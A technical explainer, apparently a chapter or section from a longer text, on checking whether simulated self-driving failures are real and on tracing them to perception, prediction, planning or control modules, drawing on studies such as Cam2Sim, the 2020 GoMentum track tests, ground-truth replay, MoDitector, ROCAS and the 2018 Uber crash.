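An engineer can keep a simulator's physics and replace only its images. Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cam2Sim* for a 450-metre residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars. They rebuilt the street in CARLA from a recorded drive and fitted a neural reconstruction to the same recording using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured shapes. CARLA moved the car, and the reconstruction could supply its camera images.

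A network steering from those images drove the street three times in each setting, at 20 kilometres per hour. It completed every real run and every simulated run with reconstructed images. With CARLA's own images, it failed all three times within the first quarter of the route, leaving the road twice and crashing once. Both sets of simulated runs used the same physics, so the difference came from the images.

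Even with reconstructed images, the match with reality was rough. The car was outside the driving corridor for 67% of the recorded positions, by about half a metre on average. An error of that size could easily change the verdict in a test with a 5-metre limit. All three real runs were safe, so the experiment shows that better images can remove false failures but does not show whether they preserve real ones. Cam2Sim also does not yet reconstruct moving objects, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

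Other studies compare average driving scores. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a planner trained on real data was tested on EPDMS, a rule-based driving score. It scored 62.3 with real images and 61.0 with reconstructed ones, even though it recognized roads and vehicles less accurately in the reconstructions. *RealEngine* (2025) reports a gap of about 1% on a similar score in an open-loop comparison, where the planner's decisions did not affect the images it received next.

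Small gaps like these are reassuring for ranking planners, but they don't measure how many verdicts changed. Suppose each of 1,000 scenes scores either 0 or 100. If reconstructed images turn 60 passes into failures and 47 failures into passes, the average falls by only 1.3 points even though 107 verdicts change.

*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) instead measured how far a car's path drifted over 50 clips in which it followed another vehicle or another vehicle cut in front of it. Drift is more informative for a falsifier because errors can accumulate as the car responds to what it perceives. But, as with generative world models, a falsifier may push the car well away from the recorded path, where the reconstruction is based on less data.

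### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real car

When a system interprets single images, an engineer can check a simulated failure by building the scene and photographing it. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) tested a BMW prototype that uses a vision-language model to report on a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. These reports resemble the outputs of a learned predicate, so building and photographing the scene would also be a suitable test for a falsifier's checker.

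The researchers rebuilt 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle with three participants, real objects and a doll for the baby. The work took up to six hours. Three people who had not helped develop the method judged that every photograph matched its rendered scene. The prototype then processed each image three times, and the researchers took its most frequent answer for each of 12 features.

For 89% of the features, the prototype was either right on both images or wrong on both. The results differed in only 2% of cases for features such as the driver's gender and emotion. Problems were more common with luggage partly hidden behind the front seats and with a black seat belt over a black shirt. Adjusting the rendered images to match the style of a real photograph raised the agreement rate by 2.6%. Image-generation models were less suitable because they sometimes moved the driver's arms or the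 camera, which can change the correct answer.

The 89% agreement rate includes everything the prototype got right on both images, so it doesn't measure the share of failures that carried over. Twelve features in 53 scenes make 636 comparisons, of which about 70 differed. Suppose the prototype had been wrong in 50 of these comparisons only on the rendered image, and in about 20 others only on the photograph. The agreement rate would still be 89%, but none of those 50 simulated errors would have recurred in the photographs.

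### The 2020 track study

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked a falsifier's results on a test track with a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running the Apollo 3.5 driving software. They used laser scans and photographs to build a detailed simulator copy of the track, GoMentum Station in California.

In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then continues. VerifAI varied three parameters:

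- the delay before the pedestrian starts to walk, from 7 to 15 seconds;
- the distance the pedestrian walks before hesitating, from 4 to 7 metres;
- the length of the hesitation, from 1 to 3 seconds.

The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side is only 0.95 metres away, so the car could violate the specification without nearly hitting a pedestrian beside it.

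About 2% of 1,294 simulations violated the specification. Fremont and colleagues chose seven test cases for the track. Two were unsafe in simulation, three were marginal (safe but close to unsafe cases), and two were surrounded by other safe cases. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs. The table covers the 23 runs that the paper reports:

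| Test case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
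| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

The car hit the dummy in the first run of the first unsafe case. Overall, 5 of the 8 runs of unsafe cases were unsafe on the track (62.5%), and 14 of the 15 runs of the other cases were safe (93.3%). These percentages are shares of runs, although the paper's introduction describes them as shares of test cases.

The sample is too small for the percentages to mean much on their own. The eight runs of unsafe cases were repeats of only two cases, and even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 24% to 91%. The researchers also picked the cases from plots of the results, not at random, and left out a second group of unsafe cases with long delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. The 62.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often a falsifier's counterexamples occur outside the simulator in general.

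The comparison between the groups is more useful. If the simulated verdict had no bearing on the track result and the runs were independent, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Fremont and colleagues could make this comparison only because they also ran track tests of cases that had passed in simulation. In one of those tests, the simulation had given false confidence, as the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy when the simulated distance was 5.85 metres.

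Some of the variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To allow for this, the researchers simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the actual timings from the track. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones by about a metre on average, while the repeated simulations differed from one another by 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

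Fremont and colleagues then examined the driving software's logs for the six unsafe track runs. They attributed the collision to perception, because Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Another run involved a prediction error, because Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The other four were planning failures, in which Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first.

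The first unsafe test case led to the collision, caused by a perception failure, in one run and to a planning failure in the next. The same scenario can therefore be unsafe for different reasons in different runs, so even when a scenario is unsafe both in simulation and on the track, the causes may differ. An engineer who fixed only a planning fault found in simulation might leave the perception fault that caused the collision.

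## Replaying a failure with ground-truth perception

A car's perception and planning software usually belong to different teams. Once an engineer has confirmed that the car really came too close to a pedestrian, they can use a simulator to decide which team should look first. The engineer reruns the scenario with the true positions of all objects in place of the perception software's output, and checks whether the violation disappears. The TaxiNet researchers did this when they gave their taxiing aircraft its true offset and heading.

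Suppose the car in the running example misses a pedestrian in a dark coat for 1.6 seconds and stops 4 metres away. When the replay gives the car the pedestrian's true position from the start, it brakes at once and stops 20 metres away, so the violation would not have happened without the perception error.

A learned checker can make the replay's result misleading. Suppose the car brakes after 1 second and stops safely at 10 metres, but the checker misclassifies one frame and flags the run. In the replay, the car brakes earlier, so the checker receives different images and may not make the same error. If the flag disappears, the engineer may blame the car's perception for a violation that never happened. The engineer should compute the verdict from the simulator state for both the original run and every replay.

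### Open-loop and closed-loop replay

In an open-loop replay, the engineer feeds recorded inputs to the planner and looks at its output, which does not affect later inputs. The engineer can correct the pedestrian's position in each recorded message, but the car's own position and speed stay as recorded. In a closed-loop replay, the simulation runs again and the planner's output moves the car, which changes what the car perceives afterwards.

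Open-loop and closed-loop replays can give different results. Suppose the car's network never detects the pedestrian, and the car hits them after 3 seconds at 10 metres per second. Suppose the planner also has a fault that releases the brakes below 2 metres per second and lets the car creep to within 3 metres of an obstacle. In an open-loop replay with the correct position, the planner outputs "brake" at every step, so perception seems to be the only problem. The replay can't reveal the planner's fault because the recorded car never slowed down. In a closed-loop replay, the car brakes, slows, creeps forward and violates the 5-metre limit.

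Open-loop replay can also make a working planner look faulty. After 1.5 seconds, the recorded car is 15 metres from the pedestrian and needs 10 metres to stop, so no plan can keep it more than 5 metres away. At ten plans per second, the last 15 plans before the collision all violate the specification, even if each one brakes as hard as possible. The perception error put the car in that position, and the car never gets there in a closed-loop replay.

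Closed-loop replay has its own weakness, which is that someone has to decide how other road users respond to the car's new behaviour. If the car now brakes earlier, a following car that repeats its recorded movements may run into the back of it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports simulations of what might have happened if the company's human drivers had not taken over. It cautions that the results are not definitive, because other people might have reacted differently or been distracted at the critical moment.

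Closed-loop replay also needs a scenario that a simulator can rerun. For failures that exist only as recordings, *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) and *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) instead use AI agents that diagnose the fault from the car's logs.

### Idealized substitutes

Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, automated closed-loop replay for the driving software Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. They could not simply delete a module's output, because the next module needs it as input. They replaced it with an idealized substitute, a stand-in that outputs ground truth taken from the simulator, and built one for each of four modules:

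| Module | Normal task | Idealized substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Estimates the car's own position | The simulator supplies the true position |
| Perception | Detects surrounding objects and measures their size and speed | The simulator supplies its list of objects |
| Prediction | Forecasts where those objects will go | The scenario file supplies the paths they will follow |
| Control | Turns the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands | The simulator moves the car exactly along the planned path |

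Planning has no equivalent to ground-truth perception. Wan and colleagues know of no algorithm guaranteed to find the best path in the time available, and a developer who had one would not need to debug the existing planner.

The control substitute can hide a planning fault by carrying out a plan that the real car could not. If the planner reacts late to a pedestrian and plans to stop from 10 metres per second within 3 metres, the simulator will move the car along that impossible path. The violation disappears, so the planning fault looks like a control fault. An engineer can prevent this by limiting the substitute to accelerations that the real car can achieve.

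### Finding the faulty module

The method starts with the planner:

1. Idealize every module except planning, and rerun the scenario. If the violation persists, blame planning and stop.
2. Otherwise, restore the original modules and idealize perception alone. If the violation disappears, blame perception.
3. If it persists, try prediction, control and localization in the same way, one at a time. Blame the first module whose substitute removes the violation.

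The paper is inconsistent about step 1. Wan and colleagues describe idealizing all the other components, which include perception, but their pseudocode lists only prediction, localization and control. The difference is harmless if the planner learns about objects only through the prediction module, because perfect predictions then override any perception error. But if the planner gets the colour of traffic lights directly from perception, the pseudocode version doesn't correct a misread red light, so the car runs the light and the test attributes the failure to planning. An engineer building such a tool should therefore idealize perception too.

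Step 1 tests whether a planning fault is sufficient to cause the violation when nothing else goes wrong, while the later steps test whether a module's errors were necessary for it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats these as separate kinds of explanation. A planner that handles late detections badly will pass step 1, because perfect perception is never late. The method will then attribute the violation to perception, even if a better planner would have handled the delay.

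### Violations that persist for another reason

A violation that persists when everything else is idealized does not always come from a planning fault, because in some scenarios no planner could avoid a violation.

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, measured how often this happened in a simple traffic simulator. Their planner received the exact state of the scene, so perception errors could not cause any of its collisions. After each collision, they rewound the simulation by 2 seconds and tried up to 100 other settings for the planner. If none worked, they handed the car to a separate program trained to avoid collisions. The other vehicles' driving programs also ran again, so those vehicles could respond to the car.

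In 60,000 simulations, the car had 511 collisions. Different settings would have avoided 241 of them, and the collision-avoiding program another 136. The remaining 134, or 26%, were classed as unavoidable. Step 1 of Wan and colleagues' method would have attributed all 511 collisions to planning.

"Unavoidable" here means only that two remedies failed in the last 2 seconds before the collision. The car had a top speed of 2 metres per second and could brake to a standstill in that time, so in many of these collisions another vehicle probably drove into it. Nishiyama and colleagues found one group in which the other car left its course and headed straight for the car under test. But a planner that acted earlier might have avoided some of the other collisions. An engineer should therefore check whether any planner could have avoided the collision before sending the scenario to the planning team.

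### Finding the message that mattered

Even after identifying the module responsible for a failure, an engineer still has many messages to read. Each Apollo module sends at least ten messages per second, so a test lasting one or two minutes produces 600 to 1,200 messages from a single module. Wan and colleagues' tool narrows these to one message.

For every module except planning, the tool looks for the last message whose correction would still have prevented the violation, assuming that all later messages are also correct. It finds this message by binary search, which halves the remaining interval with each replay. Suppose again that the network never detects the pedestrian and the car hits them after 3 seconds. Correct perception from the start prevents the violation, and correct perception from 3 seconds does not. The search then takes five replays:

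| Replay | Perception correct from | Car stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 s | 5 m away | Violation |
| 2 | 0.7 s | 13 m away | Safe |
| 3 | 1.1 s | 9 m away | Safe |
| 4 | 1.3 s | 7 m away | Safe |
| 5 | 1.4 s | 6 m away | Safe |

The tool reports the message at 1.4 seconds. The network's first error came much earlier, but 1.4 seconds is the last moment when a correct detection would have kept the car far enough away. Developers can add the image from that moment to the training data with the right label.

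Binary search for the last safe moment to start correcting perception assumes that an earlier correction is never worse than a later one. This holds for a pedestrian standing still. If the pedestrian is crossing, an earlier correction may slow the car so that it arrives just as they step into its lane, while a later one lets it pass in front of them. Safe and unsafe starting times then alternate, and the search may report a moment that is not the last safe one.

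For planning, the tool does the opposite and reports the first planned path that violates the specification. Planning is harder once the car is too close to an obstacle, so later plans may be bad only because an earlier one was.

Two runs of the same scenario are never identical, so the message at 1.4 seconds in one run has no exact counterpart in another. Wan and colleagues match messages by the car's position, speed and acceleration. They divide each value by a fixed unit and treat messages in the same cell of the resulting grid as equivalent. In their example, the car is at (3, 1) in one run and at (3.1, 1.05) in another, with the same speed and acceleration. With a unit of 0.2 metres, both positions fall in the same cell.

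However, nearby positions can fall in different grid cells, as 3.19 and 3.21 metres do, although they are only 2 centimetres apart. The match also doesn't account for anything outside the car. While the car waits at a junction, all its messages share one cell, even if a pedestrian walks past.

### How well it worked

Wan and colleagues first tested the tool on eight real bugs. They searched 9,711 merged code changes for words such as "collision" and could reconstruct six that cause driving violations. The other two came from PlanFuzz, an earlier testing tool. They also injected about 40 faults into the modules' messages, such as a missed object or a wrong speed, in five collision scenarios based on crash reports.

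| Faulty module | Right module | Right message | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, 7 real bugs | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 2.2–3.8 min |
| Perception, 1 real bug | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 17.2 min |
| Perception, injected | 100% | 100% | 17.2 min on average |
| Prediction, injected | 100% | 100% | 15.1 min on average |
| Planning, injected | 100% | 100% | 2.7 min on average |
| Control, injected | 100% | 80% | 20.3 min on average |
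| Localization, injected | 100% | 100% | 19.6 min on average |

The tool always found the right module, and Wan and colleagues report over 98% accuracy by message. Planning faults take less time because the tool identifies them with a single replay. An experienced researcher on the team often needed half a day or a full day to understand one run.

The one failure was a control fault. Some of the car's states in the original run did not occur in the replay, so the tool chose the message with the most similar state. That message was less than a second from the faulty one, so a developer who also looked at the messages around it would probably have found the fault.

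These results are weaker evidence than they appear from the percentages. Seven of the eight real bugs were in planning, so a tool that always answered "planning" would have been right about 88% of the time. An injected perception fault exists only in the messages that the perception substitute replaces, so we should expect the substitute to remove it. The localization figure is based on one injected fault. Each test also had only one faulty module, which Wan and colleagues assume is the usual case.

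The case study shows more clearly what developers gain. In one of the PlanFuzz bugs, the car stopped for two obstacles completely outside its lane. After the tool identified the faulty plan, Wan and colleagues compared the code that produced it with the code that ran in a similar test without a violation. Of about 400,000 lines, just 53 had run only in the failed case. They included the check on whether the car had enough room to pass, which used a fixed safety margin where it needed an adjustable one.

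### Reading the pattern of outcomes

An engineer can learn more by running all the replays than by stopping at the first one that removes the violation. Suppose a pedestrian walks towards the lane and the car fails to stop in time. In the table, perfect prediction means supplying the true path of every object, including objects that perception missed, as Wan and colleagues' substitute does.

| Perfect perception only | Perfect prediction only | Both | Likely explanation |
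|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Perception fault: the network missed the pedestrian, and the perfect predictions put them back |
| Violation | Safe | Safe | Prediction fault: the car detected the pedestrian but expected them to wait at the kerb |
| Safe | Violation | Safe | Perception fault in something the planner reads directly, such as a traffic light |
| Violation | Violation | Safe | Faults in both modules, each enough to cause the violation |
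| Violation | Violation | Violation | Fault in planning, control or localization, or a scenario that no car could survive |
| Safe in at least one | | Violation | Errors that cancel out, a change in timing, or chance |

Perfect prediction alone removes the violation in the first two rows, so replaying with it does not distinguish a missed pedestrian from a badly predicted one. Wan and colleagues' method gets these cases right because it tries perception before prediction. If the substitute predicted paths only for the objects perception had reported, a missed pedestrian would give "safe, violation, safe" instead.

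In the last row, correcting more errors makes the result worse. This can happen if the planner brakes too late but the car usually overestimates the pedestrian's speed, which makes it brake a little earlier. Perfect perception and prediction together remove this accidental protection and expose the planning fault.

Chance can produce any of these patterns, and the cause of a failure can change between runs, as it did in the track tests by Fremont and colleagues. Each entry should therefore be based on several runs. If a car violates the specification in 20% of its ordinary runs, a streak of safe replays must reach 14 before the probability of getting it by chance falls below 5%.

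### What counts as correct perception

The method assumes that each module has a correct output. In a conventional simulator, an object's position and size are exact, but its class can depend on how the classes are defined. A person pushing a bicycle could be labeled as a pedestrian, or as a pedestrian and a bicycle, and the car may respond differently to each labeling. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye et al., 2024) shows a real case in which a Tesla braked for a stop sign printed on a roadside billboard. A perception module could correctly report that stop sign and still cause the planner to brake unnecessarily if nothing marked the sign as part of an advertisement.

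Correct prediction is harder to define. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, the scenario file fixes how long the hesitating pedestrian pauses before taking a step, but no predictor could work that out by watching the pedestrian. If perfect prediction prevents a violation in this scenario, the real prediction module may still have done as well as anyone could expect.

Ground-truth perception can also include objects that no sensor could detect. Suppose a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van, 12 metres ahead of a car that the falsifier started at 10 metres per second. The simulator's object list includes the pedestrian while they are still behind the van, so the car may brake early enough in the replay. If it does, the failure is attributed to perception and goes to the perception team, even though no real system could have seen the pedestrian in time to avoid the collision.

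Delays cause a similar error. Suppose the perception software takes 0.3 seconds to process an image, which is within its requirements, and a faulty planner waits another 1.3 seconds before braking. The car brakes after 1.6 seconds and stops 4 metres from the pedestrian. If the substitute delivers the pedestrian's position instantly, the car brakes after 1.3 seconds and stops 7 metres away. The replay makes perception look responsible, although the planner caused most of the delay.

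*Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020) reports that a planner with perfect perception and prediction avoided every collision in a set of example scenarios, a result the paper calls unrealistic. The planner did collide when the researchers added simulated errors of the kind that real modules make.

An engineer can make the ground-truth substitute more realistic by removing hidden or out-of-range objects and delaying its output by the normal processing time. The replay then tests whether a perception system that works as well as its sensors allow would have prevented the violation. This standard is fairer to the perception team, but someone has to decide how good the sensors and software ought to be.

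### Changing the scene or the settings instead

Feng and colleagues' tool first searches for the smallest change to the scene that prevents an accident, then for the smallest change to the software's settings that does the same. It does not replace any modules.

In one example, a car running the driving software LAV stops for no reason in a roundabout. A network estimates from camera images how likely it is that the car should brake, and the car brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. A red truck, which looks a little like a red traffic light, raises the estimate to about 0.2. The car drives on if the tool removes the truck or raises the threshold to 0.5, but not if the tool raises the maximum speed. The tool therefore identifies the truck as the trigger and the threshold as the faulty setting.

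Ground-truth replay would instead attribute the stop to perception, because it would replace the network's estimate with zero, since there is no reason to brake. Either this correction or the settings change would have prevented the stop. The methods give different answers because one may change only settings and the other only a module's output. Neither shows which repair is better. A threshold of 0.5 might also make the car ignore a real red light when the network's confidence is low.

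Feng and colleagues add the condition that the car must follow nearly the same path as before until shortly before the accident. Otherwise, the tool could prevent any collision by keeping the car parked. The condition is also useful for ground-truth replay, because a car with perfect perception may detect a distant obstacle that it originally missed, stop for it, and never reach the pedestrian. The engineer can avoid this by switching to the true positions only a few seconds before the violation.

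### The 2018 Uber crash

The fatal accident in Tempe shows how hard it can be to assign blame even with a detailed record. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
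| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

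Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it never had a long enough track to detect that she was crossing. By default, the software also did not predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never consistently classified her as one.

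Wan and colleagues use this crash to motivate their method, although their experiments do not include it. They point out that the wrong predictions could have come from a fault in the prediction module or from the changing classifications it received. The investigators' account suggests that a replay with perfect perception would probably avoid the crash, because with a steady and correct classification the software could have tracked her across the road and braked. A replay with perfect prediction would probably avoid it too, and so might a simpler change that kept her earlier positions when her classification changed. Wan and colleagues' method would attribute the crash to perception because it tests perception first.

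That answer would be defensible but incomplete. One of Uber's repairs was to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, so that the software could tolerate an unstable classifier. Repairing a necessary cause would have worked, but other repairs may be easier or prevent more crashes.

The car's response to emergencies also played a part. When the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such cases, the software was designed to wait 1 second before braking, and then to slow the car only gradually if it could no longer avoid the collision. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. By a rough calculation, braking at the limit from the moment of recognition would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour, ignoring the time the brakes need to build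 up force.

A replay with perfect perception would not reveal this weakness, because the car would brake early and no emergency would arise. Uber had added the 1-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The emergency response was therefore designed around unreliable perception, and testing either one with a perfect version of the other would miss this connection.

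*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a similar problem in Apollo, a simulated collision in which it detected a pedestrian only intermittently until about half a second before impact. Apollo's planner follows a different rule for pedestrians within 15 metres, stopping only if it detects one on its planned path. The researchers attribute the collision to both perception and planning.

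Two companies simulated the Tempe crash afterwards. Volvo, which made the car, tested its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the system detected the pedestrian only within 50 metres. Investigators did not know her exact movements, so Volvo tried 20 combinations of walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. In the 17 cases, it did not have to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a real car of the same model on a closed course with a moving dummy. The car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it, which suggests that assuming ideal sensors had not distorted Volvo's result much.

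Uber simulated the crash using its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. The new version classified the pedestrian correctly at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that the revised software would have prevented the crash. But Uber had changed how the software classified objects, predicted paths and handled emergencies. The simulation tested all these changes together, so it does not show which of them was enough.

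The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system while she was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. Replaying the software modules could not have identified this cause, because the operator was not part of the software.

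## When replay gives no clear answer: several faulty modules, missing ground truth and end-to-end drivers

Ground-truth replay works well when one module is at fault and an engineer can replace its output with the truth. Many failures don't meet those conditions. In a preliminary study for *MoDitector*, two search tools, AVFuzzer and BehAVExplor, each spent six hours looking for crashes by the driving software Pylot. No single module was at fault in 47 of the 98 failures AVFuzzer found and 190 of the 265 BehAVExplor found.

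These counts depend on how large an error must be before a module counts as faulty, and on when the error occurs.

### Measuring each module's error

A module that receives bad input may produce bad output without being at fault, so *MoDitector* tries to judge each module on what it received:

| Module | Error measure | Correction for errors upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Poor overlap between detected and true bounding boxes, with near objects counting more | None, because perception comes first |
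| Prediction | Largest distance between predicted and true paths, with near objects counting more | The tool shifts the true path by the perception error |
| Planning | Number of points where the planned path hits an object | The tool uses the object positions that the planner received |
| Control | Difference between planned and actual position and speed | The tool accepts the plan as correct |

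If perception places a cyclist 1 metre too far left, for example, the tool moves the cyclist's true future path 1 metre left before comparing it with the prediction. This assumes the perception error stays the same for the next half second or so.

The perception measure has weaknesses of its own. Its formula is

error = 1 − average of ((D − d) / D × overlap)

where D is the perception range, d is the distance to the object, and overlap is 1 for a perfect box. A perfectly detected car at 60% of the range therefore has an error of 0.6, which is above the tool's tolerance of 0.5. The average also covers only detected objects, so, as the paper defines it, a pedestrian whom the network misses completely adds nothing to the error.

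*MoDitector* counts only errors in the last 0.5 seconds before a crash, on the grounds that earlier ones have less influence on the result. Suppose the network in the running example misses the pedestrian for 2.4 seconds. When it detects the pedestrian, the car is 6 metres away, and it hits the pedestrian about 0.7 seconds later despite braking as hard as it can. Perception is correct during the last half second, but every path available to the planner ends in a collision. The tool would find an error only in planning, although the perception error had already made the crash unavoidable.

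### How often an error causes a failure

The *MoDitector* researchers also took 100 runs that had ended safely and added random noise to one module's output at a time. They repeated each test three times. The table gives the average share of runs that then failed:

| Module | Small noise | Moderate noise | Extreme noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 3% (boxes changed by up to 10%) | 4% (20%) | 19% (50%) |
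| Prediction | 1% (points moved by up to 0.1 m) | 17% (0.5 m) | 45% (1 m) |
| Planning | 3% (0.1 m) | 15% (0.2 m) | 31% (0.5 m) |

The paper reports 6% for moderate perception noise, but its three repeats average 4%. The perception noise only resized or shifted boxes, so the low figures in that row do not apply to missed objects.

Prediction noise of 0.1 metres caused a failure in about 1% of runs, yet the tool counts any larger prediction error as a fault. Some failures with several "faulty" modules therefore probably had one decisive fault and a harmless error elsewhere. The same category includes any failure in which no module exceeded its tolerance. The 48% and 72% are shares of failures that the tool could not attribute to one module, and the share that had several causes may be lower.

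Even when several modules contribute to a failure, one repair may be enough. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software, which found that failures often involved several communicating components even when the fix was in a single file.

### What the repair rates show

*MoDitector* searches for failures caused by one chosen module. Its score rises with that module's error, falls with the average error of the others, and falls with the distance to a collision. It found about 217 single-module failures, compared with 79 for the best of the other tools. The researchers then reran each failure and replaced the suspected module's output from its first error in the half-second window:

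| Suspected module | Failures found | Failures prevented | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 89.2% | True bounding boxes |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 89.3% | Paths that the objects took in the original run |
| Planning | 71.7 | 100% | Immediate braking |
| Control | 14.3 | 100% | Immediate braking |

The counts are averages of three repeats. The perception and prediction figures are reasonable evidence, because the replacements correct only what those modules got wrong. In the remaining 11% of cases, the later modules still acted unsafely on correct information, or it was already too late to prevent the crash.

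The 100% figures are much weaker evidence. Nobody knows the correct plan for an arbitrary scene, so the researchers used immediate braking as "ground truth" for both planning and control. But braking can prevent a crash whatever caused it. If the car's network never detects the pedestrian, a command to brake after 1 second still stops the car 10 metres away. By this test, the planner would be at fault even though it received no information about the pedestrian. The test also can't distinguish planning faults from control faults, because it replaces both outputs with immediate braking.

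To interpret the 100% figure, the researchers could also apply immediate braking to the failures they attributed to perception and prediction. If braking prevented nearly all of those too, its success would not be evidence of a planning fault.

### Two cases where replacing one module misleads

Suppose the network in the running example detects the pedestrian only after 1.6 seconds, when the car is 14 metres away. Suppose the planner also has a fault that makes it wait until any pedestrian is 14 metres away before braking. The car stops at these distances from the pedestrian:

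| | Faulty planner | Correct planner |
|---|---|---|
| Late detection | 4 m | 4 m |
| Perfect perception | 4 m | 20 m |

Correcting either module alone changes nothing, so an engineer who tries one replacement at a time would conclude that neither is at fault. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined because either cause alone would have been enough. Wan and colleagues' replay method would find the planning fault in its first step and stop there. After the planning team repaired the planner, the car would still stop 4 metres away. Engineers should therefore rerun a counterexample after each repair, even when the diagnosis seemed certain.

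The opposite can also happen. Suppose the network reports the pedestrian 1 metre too far away, which is within the 1-metre position error its requirements allow. The planner aims to stop 5.5 metres from the reported position, which leaves no room for such an error. A more cautious planner would aim for 7 metres.

| | Original planner | More cautious planner |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 m too far away | 4.5 m | 6 m |
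| Perfect perception | 5.5 m | 7 m |

Replay with perfect perception prevents the violation, which points to perception as the cause. But the network met its requirements, and the planner could not handle an error that its designers should have expected. Changing the planner would also protect the car from the same error in other scenes.

### Sharing responsibility

Engineers can divide responsibility among modules using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the effect of correcting a module over every order in which they could correct them all. In the example with two large faults, the first correction adds nothing and the second adds 16 metres in either order, so each module is responsible for 8 metres, or half.

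In the example with a small perception error, correcting perception adds 1 metre and changing the planner adds 1.5, in either order, so perception gets 40% of the responsibility and planning gets 60%. But these shares depend on the replacement planner. If it aimed to stop 9 metres away, planning's share would rise to 78%, even though the original planner would be no worse.

Counting only whether the car passes or fails removes this dependence, but it gives each module half the responsibility in both examples, even though one car needs two repairs and the other needs only one. The tables of outcomes are a better guide to what to repair.

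Checking whether each module met its own requirements divides responsibility more fairly between the teams. By that standard, both teams have a fault to repair in the first example, and only the planning team does in the second. If no requirement limits the position error, the two teams need to agree on a limit before either can be held responsible.

Testing every combination of original and corrected modules is slow. Four modules have 16 combinations, so running each ten times requires 160 simulations. *MoDitector* took 173 seconds on average to simulate a scenario. At that rate, testing one counterexample would take nearly eight hours.

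### Changing the scene and comparing the messages

ROCAS, the tool with which Feng and colleagues change first the scene and then the settings, avoids this cost by comparing two runs:

1. Find a slightly different scene in which the accident does not happen.
2. Compare the messages that the modules sent in the two runs, and score the difference at each moment from 0 to 1.
3. For each type of message, find when the difference jumps above its usual level.
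4. Work backwards from the control commands to the module whose messages changed first, allowing at most 3 seconds between one jump and the next.

ROCAS then searches only that module's settings. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and the largest of its four main modules, planning, has 222. Without this reduction, the search found no faulty setting in 12 hours.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types and found a responsible setting for ten types. The remaining two types covered only seven accidents. In one, other vehicles hit the car from the side or rear, and in the second, the car had no feasible route to its destination. They attribute both types to missing features, which no change of settings could supply.

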